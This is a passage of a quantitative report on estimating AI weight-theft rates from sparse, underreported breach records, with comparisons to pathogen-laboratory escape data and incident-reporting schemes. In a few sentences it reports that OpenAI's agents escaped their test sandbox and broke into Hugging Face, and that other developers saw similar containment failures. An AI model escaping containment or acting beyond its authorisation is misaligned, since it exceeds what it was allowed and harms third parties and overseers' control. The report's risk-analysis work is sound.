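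With no thefts in 30 developer-years, the posterior is Gamma(0.5, 30). Its mean is 0.5/30, or about 1.7% a year, and its 95th percentile is about 6.4%. Given the prior, there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 6.4%, an interpretation that a 95% confidence bound does not allow.

The estimate depends heavily on the prior, however. The record contains no events, so the half event in the numerator came entirely from the Jeffreys prior. A flat prior, Gamma(1, 0), which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives a mean of 3.3% and a 95th percentile of 10%, the same figure as the rule of three. Both priors are defensible, and their means differ by a factor of two, so quoting the mean to two decimal places overstates its precision.

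A single event would also triple the estimate. If one of the six developers had its weights stolen tomorrow, the Jeffreys mean would rise from 0.5/30, or about 1.7%, to 1.5/30, or 5%. Counting one leak by a customer as a theft would have the same effect.

The range narrows slowly as events accumulate. Two events in 30 developer-years give a mean of 8.3%, with a 5% chance that the rate is below 1.9% and a 5% chance that it is above 18%. The two confirmed losses of secrets in the real 19 developer-years give a mean of about 13% and a range from 3% to 29%. Chance alone therefore leaves the rate of such losses uncertain by a factor of nearly ten, which is about as much uncertainty as all the disputes over what to count create.

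### From a rate to a forecast

Over another three years, the same six developers would add 18 developer-years. At the Jeffreys mean of 1.7%, the expected number of thefts is 18 × 0.5/30 = 0.3, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. At the rule-of-three bound of 10%, the expected number is 1.8 and the chance of at least one is 83%.

The table gives the same calculation for a wider set of rates, next to the chance that each rate would have produced the clean record.

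| Yearly rate per developer | Chance of no theft in the past 30 developer-years | Chance of at least one theft in the next 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 2% |
| 1% | 74% | 16% |
| 1.7% (Jeffreys mean) | 61% | 26% |
| 5% | 22% | 59% |
| 6.4% (Jeffreys 95th percentile) | 15% | 68% |
| 10% (rule of three) | 5% | 83% |

The middle column shows why "it has never happened" is such weak evidence here. The chance of a clean record is 97% if the rate is 0.1% a year and 74% if it is 1%. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a 57% chance. Yet over the next three years, the higher rate implies about nine times the risk. Even at 5% a year, a clean record would be only a bit lucky.

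Lowering the upper bound to 1% a year would take 300 developer-years without a theft, or 50 years for six developers. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 developer-years, or 500 years for the same six. Even if no thefts occur, the record of AI companies will not establish a rate that low within the useful life of any current model.

The 26% is slightly too high because it assumes the rate is exactly 1.7%, the posterior mean. The posterior covers a range of rates, and most of its probability lies below the mean. Averaging the forecast over all these rates gives a chance of no theft of (30/48)⁰·⁵, or 79%, where 48 is the past exposure plus the future exposure. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 21%. The difference between 21% and 26% matters little here, but it becomes large when future exposure is much greater than past exposure.

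### Combining a general rate with a site's own record

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. To estimate the chance of a reactor accident, they need the yearly rate of events such as a large pipe break, which most plants have never had. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance et al., 2003), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the methods. The analyst turns generic data from many plants into a prior, then updates it with the record of the plant being studied.

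The same method would work for AI developers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evidence from comparable organisations supports a prior of Gamma(2, 50), with a mean of 4% a year. Adding 30 developer-years without a theft gives Gamma(2, 80), with a mean of 2.5%. The 2.5% is a weighted average of the generic rate of 4%, with a weight of 50/80, and the developers' observed rate of zero, with a weight of 30/80.

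A single developer with four clean years would get Gamma(2, 54), with a mean of 3.7%. Its own record barely changes the estimate, because four clean years are what one would expect at a rate of 4%. A company that cites its clean record against the general rate is giving that record much more weight than it deserves.

The hard part is choosing b, the number of years that the generic evidence is worth. If the organisations behind the generic rate have very different underlying rates, their average is a poor guide to any one of them, and b should be small. Setting b to their total exposure would be right only if they all had the same underlying rate and the AI developer shared it. With 100 organisations supplying ten years each, b would be 1,000 years, and the generic evidence would far outweigh any AI developer's own record.

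### Pooling when sites differ

An analyst can estimate b from the differences between sites. In an invented example, ten laboratories each have 20 years of records. Three had no breaches, four had one each, two had two each, and one had eight. Together they had 16 breaches in 200 laboratory-years, or 0.08 breaches per laboratory per year.

If all ten shared that rate, each would have 1.6 breaches on average, and the chance that a particular laboratory had eight or more would be about one in 4,000. So they almost certainly don't share it, and 8% would be the wrong rate for nearly all of them.

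A Poisson count has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equal to its mean, so chance alone would give these counts a variance of 1.6. The actual variance is 5.6. The remaining 4.0 comes from real differences between the laboratories. Dividing it by 20² gives the variance of the yearly rates, 0.01. The gamma distribution with a mean of 0.08 and a variance of 0.01 is Gamma(0.64, 8).

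This distribution describes how the rate varies from one laboratory to another, and it can serve as the prior for each of them:

| Breaches in 20 years | The laboratory's own average | Estimate after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 40% | 31% |

Pooling moves every laboratory's estimated rate towards the common average, and moves the rates furthest from it the most. Laboratories with no recorded breaches no longer have an implausible rate of zero, and the laboratory with the highest rate gets a lower estimate, which allows for some bad luck. The effect is fairly weak because b is only 8, which means the group's 200 years of records count for as much as eight years of a laboratory's own. If the laboratories had been more alike, b would have been larger.

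Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. With only ten sites, the one bad laboratory accounts for most of the variance, and leaving it out would change the prior completely. A fuller method, hierarchical Bayes, also treats a and b as uncertain, which widens the ranges to reflect the small number of sites.

None of this can be done with data from AI developers alone. If every developer has had zero thefts, the counts are identical and can't show which companies are safer. Five of the six developers in the example might have a rate of 0.5% a year while the sixth has 7.5%. Their average would still be 1.7%, and the chance of at least one theft somewhere in three years would still be 26%. The pooled figure is good enough for a government worried about any theft at all, but it is misleading for the companies, because over those three years the safer five would each run a risk of 1.5%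 and the sixth a risk of 20%.

### When the assumptions fail

Unlike a pipe break, a theft happens when someone chooses to commit it. An intelligence service might wait until a model is worth the effort, or until it has found a technique that works on several companies at once. After a successful theft, other groups may copy the method, or the victim may fix the vulnerability, leading the thieves to target a less secure competitor. In either case, one theft changes the chance of the next, so the events are not independent.

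Clustering makes a clean record even less informative. Suppose a hostile intelligence service mounts a major campaign in one year out of ten, on average, and each campaign succeeds against three of the six developers. The long-run rate is then 5% per developer-year. If thefts occurred independently at that rate, the chance that all six developers would go five years without a theft would be 22%. With campaigns, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%, even though the average rate is the same.

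A shared supplier has a similar effect. Frontier developers rent computing from some of the same cloud companies and rely on much of the same software. If the only realistic way to steal weights were through one supplier that serves all six developers, and anyone who broke into it got everybody's weights, the 30 developer-years would amount to five years of watching one supplier. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3/5, or 60% a year, for the supplier and therefore for each developer, whose bound was previously 10%. The Jeffreys mean would rise from 1.7% to 10%.

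The forecast for the industry doesn't change. At 10% a year, the supplier again has a 26% chance of at least one incident over the next three years. But in that incident all six developers would lose their weights on the same day, including any that had spent heavily on their own defences. Real companies fall between these extremes because they share some routes and not others, so their effective exposure is smaller than the count of developer-years suggests.

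A constant rate is probably the worst of these assumptions, because frontier models keep becoming more valuable to steal. If the rate doubles each year, the simplest calculation uses the Jeffreys mean of 1.7% for the first year of the forecast, then 3.3% and 6.7%. The expected number of thefts across six developers is then 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the chance of at least one is 50%, compared with 26% at a constant rate.

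Even that is too low if the rate has been doubling every year all along, because the early years then had lower rates and are weaker evidence about the current one. If r is the rate in the most recent year, the rates in the four years before it were r/2, r/4, r/8 and r/16, and all five add up to about 1.94r. For six developers, the record is therefore equivalent to only 11.6 developer-years at rate r, and the upper bound on r is 3/11.6, or 26% a year. The next three years, at 2r, 4r and 8r, are equivalent to 84 developer-years at rate r. Averaging over the posterior as before, the chance of no theft in those three years is (11.6/95.6)⁰·⁵, or 35%, so the chance of at least one is 65%, compared with 21% under a constant rate.

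Defences also improve, and they could improve faster than attackers do. If the rate had instead halved each year, the earlier, more dangerous years would count for more. The same record would then be equivalent to 186 developer-years at the latest rate, and the upper bound on the current rate would be 1.6%. A record with no breaches fits a doubling rate and a halving rate equally well if the rate is low enough, so the choice between bounds of 26% and 1.6% has to rest on evidence about attackers and defences.

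## Correcting for breaches that are never seen or reported

The bounds above assume that the public would have heard about any theft. But a developer may miss a theft, misjudge what the intruder took, or keep quiet. The detection-and-disclosure probability, written d, is the chance that a theft becomes public. It is very hard to measure, although adding it to the calculation is easy.

### How hidden thefts change the estimate

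If thefts happen at a rate of λ per developer-year and each independently has the same chance d of becoming known, the known thefts also follow a Poisson model, with a rate of dλ. If there are ten thefts in 100 developer-years and d is 0.3, the public hears of three on average. The chance of hearing of none in T developer-years is exp(−dλT), which is the earlier formula with dT in place of T. Partial visibility therefore reduces the effective exposure, so 30 developer-years at d = 0.3 count as only nine.

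For the six invented developers with five clean years each, the rule of three now gives an upper bound of 3/9, or 33% a year, up from 10%. For the 19 real developer-years, the bound rises from about 16% to 53%.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of d. Its last two columns start from the Jeffreys prior.

| d | Effective developer-years | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate | Chance that a hidden theft has already happened | Chance of at least one theft in the next 18 developer-years |
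|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20% | 29% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 33% | 45% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 100% | 68% | 62% |

At d = 0.1, the bound is one theft per developer per year. At that rate, about 30 thefts would have occurred in the period, and there would still be a 5% chance that the public had heard of none. As d approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, so we can't use the absence of publicly known thefts to rule out any theft rate.

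The last two columns also climb towards 100% as d falls, but only because the Jeffreys prior leaves room for very high rates. Data normally rule those rates out, but at a low d there are hardly any data. A prior based on comparable organisations gives more sensible results. Gamma(2, 50), the invented prior from earlier, has a mean of 4%. The clean record lowers that mean to 2.5% if d is 1 and to 3.4% if d is 0.3. If d is zero, the mean stays at the 4% assumed for comparable organisations. Even this prior gives a 46% chance of a hidden theft at d = 0.3, almost the same as the Jeffreys prior.

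The upper bound also has to account for uncertainty in d, not just use a best guess. If d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, its average is 0.3, but the upper bound is 77% a year rather than the 33% that the average alone would give, because if d is 0.1, thefts could be common and still leave a clean record.

It helps to break d into steps. As an invented example, suppose a company notices 75% of thefts and in 80% of those cases correctly determines that the weights were taken, and the public eventually learns of half the thefts the company identifies this way. Then d is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3. Telling the authorities is separate from these steps. If a company tells only the FBI, the theft adds to the government's count, but the public hears about it only if a prosecution or a leak follows.

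### Noticing a theft and working out what went

How soon a company notices an intruder depends heavily on who the intruder is. RAND's observation that well-resourced groups mostly stay inside a network for years suggests a low d for the attackers that matter most. The cases at AI developers range from a few days for the recorder, by OpenAI's estimate, to about two months for the state hackers in Microsoft's email. But these cases were all discovered, so they are weak evidence of how long undiscovered ones last.

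Using a single d for all attackers is therefore misleading. If d is 0.8 for ordinary criminals and 0.1 for an intelligence service, 30 developer-years with no known breach count as 24 against criminals, which gives an upper bound of 12.5% a year. They count as only three against the intelligence service, which gives an upper bound of 100%.

The Hugging Face attack shows that a company can fail to notice an intrusion by its own AI agents even when they are very active. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face had every reason to investigate strange activity on its own machines, but when somebody copies a developer's weights, there is no outside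 victim to raise the alarm.

Outsiders might recognise a stolen copy of a public model by its answers, but they are much less likely to recognise a copy of a model that its developer has never announced. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) published a list of questions, including how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful undisclosed models. The question matters partly because so few people could notice such a theft.

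Even a company that has found an intruder may not know what the intruder took. OpenAI has said it has no indications of a theft by the engineer charged over the recorder, including of source code or customer data, according to Lebanon 24, which cites a Vox report. Such a statement is more reassuring if the company would be likely to find traces of a theft. In an invented case at another company, there is a 10% chance beforehand that a suspected insider copied the weights. Finding no traces lowers that chance to about 3% if investigators would detect 70% of such copies, but only to just over 8% if they would detect 20%. Companies seldom publish anything that would let an outsider choose between those two detection rates.

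### From the company to the public

The 2023 break-in at OpenAI is the best evidence on disclosure, because the company knew about it and chose not to make it public. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident* reports that managers told employees at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, and that the New York Times broke the story about 15 months later, on 4 July 2024. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI either. Its reasons, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI messaging system hacked*, were that the hacker had stolen no user or partner data and that it believed the hacker was a single individual with no ties to a foreign power.

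Those reasons make sense for deciding whether to warn customers, but they are a poor guide to whether a government should know, since a thief could take all of a company's weights without touching customer records. OpenAI also judged for itself who the hacker was, without the agency best placed to check.

A delay like this matters to the estimate even when the truth eventually comes out. If every theft took 15 months to become public, the most recent 15 months of the record would be blank. For six developers that is 7.5 of the 30 developer-years, which raises the upper bound from 10% to 13%. With d at 0.3 as well, the bound is 44%. (Friendly intruders can be slow too: Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 and published its account in mid-September.)

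The law does little to shorten the wait. KQED, reporting on AI agents that escape from tests, found no mandatory public disclosure regime in force. California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to notify a state office within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, but only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. A quiet theft of weights would not immediately cause any of these harms. US stock-market rules do require listed companies, including Google and Meta, to disclose cyber incidents that would matter to investors, but privately held developers have no such duty under those rules.

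KQED also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had had none. Alper reported that by the time of Khanna's letters at the end of September, Meta and Google were also saying they had seen similar behaviour from their agents. A July count that listed them as having had no such incidents would have needed correcting within about ten weeks. There is no reason to think that a developer's silence about human intruders is better evidence that it has had none.

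### Warnings from inside OpenAI

The New York Times learned of the 2023 break-in from people who knew about it, so disclosure can depend on whether employees feel free to talk. In 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley pressed OpenAI to show that it wasn't silencing its staff. OpenAI replied that it had voided its non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees that May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). Such provisions lower d because they bar people from criticising their employer.

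Some OpenAI employees had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report NDTV carried. They told senior leaders and the board that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 one researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the break-in.

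The complaint that bears most directly on d came from three people, who said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers stress-test new models, and that employees often modified those tools without anyone testing the changes for security problems. Such lax controls raise the true breach rate, because intruders can get in more easily, and also make each breach more likely to go unnoticed.

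It would be a mistake to turn these warnings into a number, because most of the sources are anonymous and people who are satisfied with their employer's security rarely contact reporters. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It has had a new security chief since October 2024. Still, the warnings make a high d hard to defend for OpenAI's earlier years, which make up a good part of the 19 developer-years in the count.

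### Asking the companies directly

If companies hold records that the public can't see, one obvious remedy is to ask for them. On 30 September 2026, Khanna wrote to the five American developers asking for data on attempts to take weights and for details of their defences. He wrote that China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing an advanced model's weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

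Two Republican senators, Grassley and Jim Banks, had tried something similar in the spring. They sent identical letters to nine companies, with nine questions and a deadline of 20 May, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). They asked how the companies vet their staff and, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), whether the companies have policies to notify the US government when they detect a security threat. The fact that the senators had to ask is fair evidence that companies have no general duty to notify the government of such threats.

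Neither set of letters appears to have produced a published answer, and a letter from a member of Congress doesn't oblige anyone to reply. Full answers to Khanna would still be valuable, because they would remove the disclosure step from d for five companies. The companies would need a shared definition of an attempt, or one might report every fraudulent email and another only the intruders who made some progress. Their answers could cover only the attempts they know about.

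### Break-in tests as a second source of data

Developers can have testers try to break in rather than wait for real intruders. The strict count leaves out the bug-bounty break-ins by Hacktron at OpenAI and Cathedral at Anthropic, but they are evidence of how hard it is to get in.

CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* quotes Hacktron's researchers as saying they reached OpenAI's code store less than 72 hours after their first discovery. An older Claude model had struggled to find a way in, but a newer one, which Anthropic released the same day, produced a working attack in about three hours, according to Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri*. OpenAI confirmed the incident to AFP and said it had fixed the flaws. Cathedral's agents broke into Anthropic in under 12 hours. The Washington Post, which saw a draft of Cathedral's report, was the first to report that break-in,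 and UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* adds that Anthropic informed federal officials.

Inc. Russia has the fullest summary of the disagreement over how bad the Anthropic result was. Anthropic thought Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI startup Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious, a sign that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration reasoned that if a new company could get in, Chinese agencies would have little difficulty. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic is a neutral judge, because Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to federal agencies and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares.

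The official's inference is correct but limited. A yearly breach rate is roughly the number of serious attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. These tests are evidence about the chance of success, but they don't measure how often a hostile service tries. They also stop well short of the weights. Quick entry into business systems is compatible with a very low chance of weight theft, or with a fairly high one if a patient intruder could use the same foothold for months.

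Nobody can work out a success rate from two successes either. A team that fails to break into OpenAI has nothing to announce, so nearly all published tests would be successes even if 95% of attempts failed. To get a rate, somebody has to record each test before it starts, as the organisers of mock attacks on nuclear plants can.

Break-in tests that a company's leaders commission without telling its security staff could measure what share of intrusions the staff notice, which no other source can do. The leaders know exactly how many intrusions there were and can check how many the staff caught. Anthropic's claim to have flagged some of Cathedral's activity is some evidence of this share, but one case is far too few to estimate it. If the staff caught 15 of 20 test intrusions, the 95% range for the true share would still be about 51% to 91%. That share would also apply only to hired testers,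 who may be easier to detect than an intelligence service with a year to spend.

### Making companies report

The law requires companies in aviation, nuclear power and the life sciences to report incidents. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal duty for AI developers modelled on these requirements. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

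The deadline is in line with those in the reporting systems Ortega draws on. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on the severity of the event. Laboratories have 24 hours to report that a genetically modified organism has escaped containment, and aircraft operators must report accidents immediately. All of them must also report certain events that harmed nobody. In 2024, for example, a nuclear utility reported that a secondary containment, a structure that limits the release of radiation after a meltdown, had been out of order for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

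These near misses are the most useful data for estimating rates. Weight thefts may be too rare to count for decades, but intrusions that got within one or two steps of the weights might happen often enough to estimate both their rate and the share that go further. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear regulator put resident inspectors in every plant and turned to calculating explicit probabilities of accidents.

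Ortega's scheme would need some extension to do this for weights. It covers incidents caused by publicly released models, so it would not cover a theft from the developer's own servers unless the security case included a claim about the weights. A claim that no unauthorised person can reach the network where the weights are stored would make many near misses reportable.

A count of breaches needs very little sensitive detail. Most companies would first object to reporting on the grounds that a report describes a weakness, perhaps before anyone has fixed it, and that a government file of such reports would be an attractive target. Cathedral told the makers of the affected software about the flaws and left the products' names out of its public report, but readers could still learn from it that somebody had got in and what they had reached. An agency could similarly receive the particulars in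 confidence and publish yearly totals.

Liability is a harder problem. A company about to sell shares has good reason not to put in writing, within 24 hours, that it may have lost its most valuable asset, because shareholders and customers could use the document in court. American law partly addresses this problem in aviation by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages. Legislators could give AI incident reports similar protection, but this would make it harder for people harmed by a breach to prove their case.

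Companies might also report so much that nobody can find the serious events. Ortega replies that most events weaken no claim in the security case, so the developer needn't report them, and that having the claims in writing beforehand lets staff decide quickly. He admits that this tempts developers to claim as little as possible, and suggests, as one remedy, that the agency review each security case before release and insist on certain broad claims. It is doubtful that staff can judge within a day whether an event "weakens" a broad claim, and he leaves the standard of evidence open. For counting breaches, though, too many reports are a much smaller problem than too few, because an analyst can discard the trivial ones.

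In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported wider incident reporting in submissions to California's governor, including reporting of cases in which models get round their restrictions or exceed their authority, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Those examples are agent incidents, which are less awkward for a company to admit than having employed a spy. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun voluntarily sharing information to detect distillation, but they are warning each other about a shared problem rather than disclosing their own security lapses.

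A reporting duty covers only thefts that a company has noticed. In the invented breakdown above, where half of the recognised thefts stay private, a law that everyone obeyed would double d from 0.3 to 0.6 and cut the upper bound from 33% to 17%. Raising d further would require companies to notice more thefts, and Ortega leaves open how hard they should have to look. A duty to report discovered thefts even gives a careless company a reason to discover fewer. Anthropic's submission includes a proposal that might offset this incentive, in which companies would pay for independent evaluators with access to internal information through a common fund managed by the state. If those evaluators could also run secret break-in tests and publish the share that went unnoticed, analysts would have a measured value for the first factor in d.

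## Accident rates at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

Laboratories that work with dangerous viruses and bacteria have much the same problem as AI developers. Serious escapes are rare, staff may not notice them, and nobody can retrieve a virus once it is spreading. But these laboratories have a far longer history, several countries require them to report accidents, and researchers have published and publicly debated yearly escape rates per laboratory.

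A laboratory's biosafety level (BSL) rates how strictly it contains the biological agents it handles, on a scale from 1 to 4. A BSL-3 laboratory, for example, has double-door entry, filtered air, and low pressure that makes air flow inwards (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*). A laboratory-acquired infection is one that someone catches through laboratory work, and it becomes an escape when that person goes home without knowing they are infected.

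### A 0.2% chance of escape per year

Twenty-two virologists announced in 2013 that they wanted to make a deadly bird flu spread through the air between mammals in order to study it. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) tried to estimate how likely such a virus was to escape from a lab.

The data came from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, which keeps records on laboratories registered to hold "select agents", the microbes and toxins that American law controls most tightly. Between 2004 and 2010, the CDC documented four undetected or unreported infections at BSL-3 laboratories. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated during those seven years. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years works out to about a 0.2% chance of escape per laboratory per year.

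If p is the yearly chance of an escape from one laboratory, the chance of at least one escape over n laboratory-years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is nearly the same as the Poisson formula used earlier. Klotz and Sylvester assumed that ten laboratories would do the bird flu work for ten years, so n is 100. With p at 0.2%, the chance of at least one escape during the whole programme is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

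These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only four events. With the Jeffreys prior, the 90% range is 0.08% to 0.41% for the yearly rate and 8% to 34% for the ten-year programme. These ranges are still much narrower than any available for AI developers, because 2,044 laboratory-years is about a hundred times the 19 developer-years counted earlier.

The larger doubts are about which laboratories and infections were counted. The infections were all at BSL-3 laboratories, but the 292 laboratories included BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, and the CDC didn't supply a breakdown when Klotz and Sylvester asked. If only half were BSL-3, the rate would be 0.4%. The count would also miss any infection that was never traced to a laboratory, which is another reason 0.2% is too low. On the other hand, a laboratory knowingly making a pandemic virus would probably take more care than the average one.

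Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic at between 1% and 30%, depending mainly on how contagious the virus is and how the worker travels home. For their worst case, they combined the 30% with a much higher escape rate of 2.4% a year. At that rate, the programme has a 91% chance of at least one escape, and they multiplied this by 30% to get a 27% chance of a pandemic. This calculation counts only one escape. At 2.4% a year, the programme would have 2.4 escapes on average, and if each had its own 30% chance of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic would be 51%. The 2.4% rate is the weak point, because they took it from a disputed forecast for a laboratory in Kansas that had not yet been built.

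### The dispute over the Kansas laboratory

In January 2009, the US Department of Homeland Security chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site of the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, which was to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, New York. The new facility would study foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among livestock, in a major livestock region. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, government auditors had already found fault with the department's analysis of the danger, so Congress ordered a new risk assessment. Congress also had the Academies review that assessment and withheld construction funds until the review was finished.

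The first assessment, in 2010, put the chance that a release would cause an infection at nearly 70% over the laboratory's 50-year life, with damage of $9 billion to $50 billion. This is equivalent to a yearly chance of about 2.4%, since 0.976⁵⁰ is about 0.3. The National Academies thought the risks and costs could well be significantly higher.

Homeland Security's second assessment, in 2012, put the chance of an escape at 0.11% over the same 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year. The estimated yearly risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100 in two years, while the laboratory was still unbuilt. Its design had changed in the meantime. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, a vice president of Kansas State University, next to the site, was comforted that the structure would now meet nuclear standards rather than those for a tornado shelter. But tornadoes had contributed little to the first assessment's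 estimate of 70%. The most likely escape routes in that assessment were contaminated objects and workers without respirators, which thicker walls would not stop.

The National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, also reviewed the second assessment. In *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012), its committee called the methods generally acceptable but some of the assumptions unacceptable. Homeland Security's contractors had listed 142 events that could release the virus, drawn a tree of the safeguards that would have to fail in each, and multiplied the failure probabilities along every branch. This is standard practice in nuclear engineering, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the hundreds of numbers that go into it.

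Workers without respirators had accounted for about half of the original 70%. The second assessment removed most of that by assuming that everyone who worked with infected animals would always wear one. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012), that is not the policy at foot-and-mouth laboratories around the world, and the committee suspected that the 2010 result had prompted the new rule. The contractors also assumed that a respirator would fail 2.5% of the time. They cited one study that found a failure rate of around 75% among workers cleaning up after Hurricane Katrina, and another that found about 25% when masks fitted badly. They divided the 25% by ten because the laboratory would require masks to fit.

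Errors like these multiply. If three probabilities along a branch are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low, enough to produce nearly the whole gap between the two assessments. The committee pointed out that a tenfold bias looks minor in one input but shifts the answer by many orders of magnitude when several inputs in a row share it.

Its other main criticism was that the contractors had treated all failures as independent. Suppose two air filters in a row are each out of order on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both are out on one day in 10,000. If half of each filter's failures come from missed maintenance visits that disable both, both are out on at least one day in 200, or at least 50 times as often.

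Although other errors made the risk look smaller, the committee thought that the contractors had overestimated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes. For earthquakes, this was partly because they used a measure of shaking that suits tall buildings rather than low ones. The overestimate makes the rest of the assessment look worse, because the contractors had still found natural hazards about 20 times more likely to cause a release than everyday operations. Everyday operations therefore accounted for only about 0.005% out of a total risk of 0.11% over 50 years. That is roughly one chance in a million per year of a release from all human mistakes and equipment faults combined, at a place where people would handle infected cattle daily.

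The committee criticised this figure but did not offer its own, and it had no view on whether to build the laboratory. Its chair, Greg Baecher, told reporters that the decision was a political or policy one about how much risk is acceptable, according to KCUR, a Kansas City radio station.

### Modelled and observed error rates

Nobody could check the 0.11% against experience, because there are few comparable laboratories. By the rule of three, showing that the yearly rate is below 1 in 46,000 would take 138,000 laboratory-years without a release. The nearest observed figure is the 0.2% a year that Klotz and Sylvester took from the CDC's records, which is about 90 times higher than 1 in 46,000. The model estimated the risk of an outbreak among livestock, while the CDC figure is for an infected worker, so the gap doesn't prove that the model was wrong. But a new laboratory that claims to be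 90 times safer than existing ones should have to explain which of its practices account for the difference.

Measured error rates for individual tasks are usually far from zero. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments with fluorescent tracers in which people made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 steps when moving liquids with a pipette. They also cite surveys in which between 2% and 17% of young researchers didn't consistently follow basic safety practices. An analyst with no data on a new laboratory could start from numbers like these, as the committee recommended, and lower them only where there is evidence that its staff do better.

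RAND's second security level for AI developers forbids keeping model weights on laptops. Thiergart's remark that some researchers still did so in 2025 suggests that this rule, like the one about respirators, is sometimes broken. A modeller could easily make the same mistake by entering the chance of a theft from a laptop as zero for any company at that level.

Models are still useful for identifying which safeguard to improve. The 2010 assessment identified unprotected workers as a major route for pathogens to escape. The planners responded, but they wrongly assumed their response would be completely effective before anyone had tried it.

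### Canada's compulsory reports

Canada has the broadest national record of laboratory accidents. Since December 2015, every facility licensed to work with microbes of at least moderate risk has had to tell the Public Health Agency of Canada, without delay, about any incident that infected someone or could have. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada* lists 40 confirmed exposure incidents among 1,048 licences in 2022 (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) and 63 among 1,057 in 2023 (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 edition (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for that year, and *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) gives those for 2016 to 2021.

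| Year | Active licences | Confirmed exposure incidents | Incidents per 100 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 835 | 43 | 5.1 |
| 2017 | 905 | 42 | 4.6 |
| 2018 | 985 | 93 | 9.4 |
| 2019 | 996 | 61 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 999 | 39 | 3.9 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 44 | 4.3 |
| 2022 | 1,048 | 40 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 1,057 | 63 | 6.0 |
| 2024 | 1,052 | 71 | 6.7 |

The counts change slightly as late reports arrive. The agency later lowered its 2022 figure to 39 and raised its 2023 rate to 6.15.

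Incidents rose by more than half between 2022 and 2023, which is more than chance would usually produce. But it is hard to tell whether laboratories became more dangerous, because they were returning to normal work after the pandemic and the agency had been running webinars and courses on how to report. The team that compiled the 2024 figures thought greater familiarity with reporting might explain part of the continuing rise.

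Some incidents went unreported even though the law required facilities to report them. In 2023, an on-site inspection found exposure incidents from as far back as 2016 that a facility had never reported. The agency says it can't estimate how many others are missing. It learns of reported incidents quickly, with a median delay of five days in 2024, whereas the public learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI after about 15 months.

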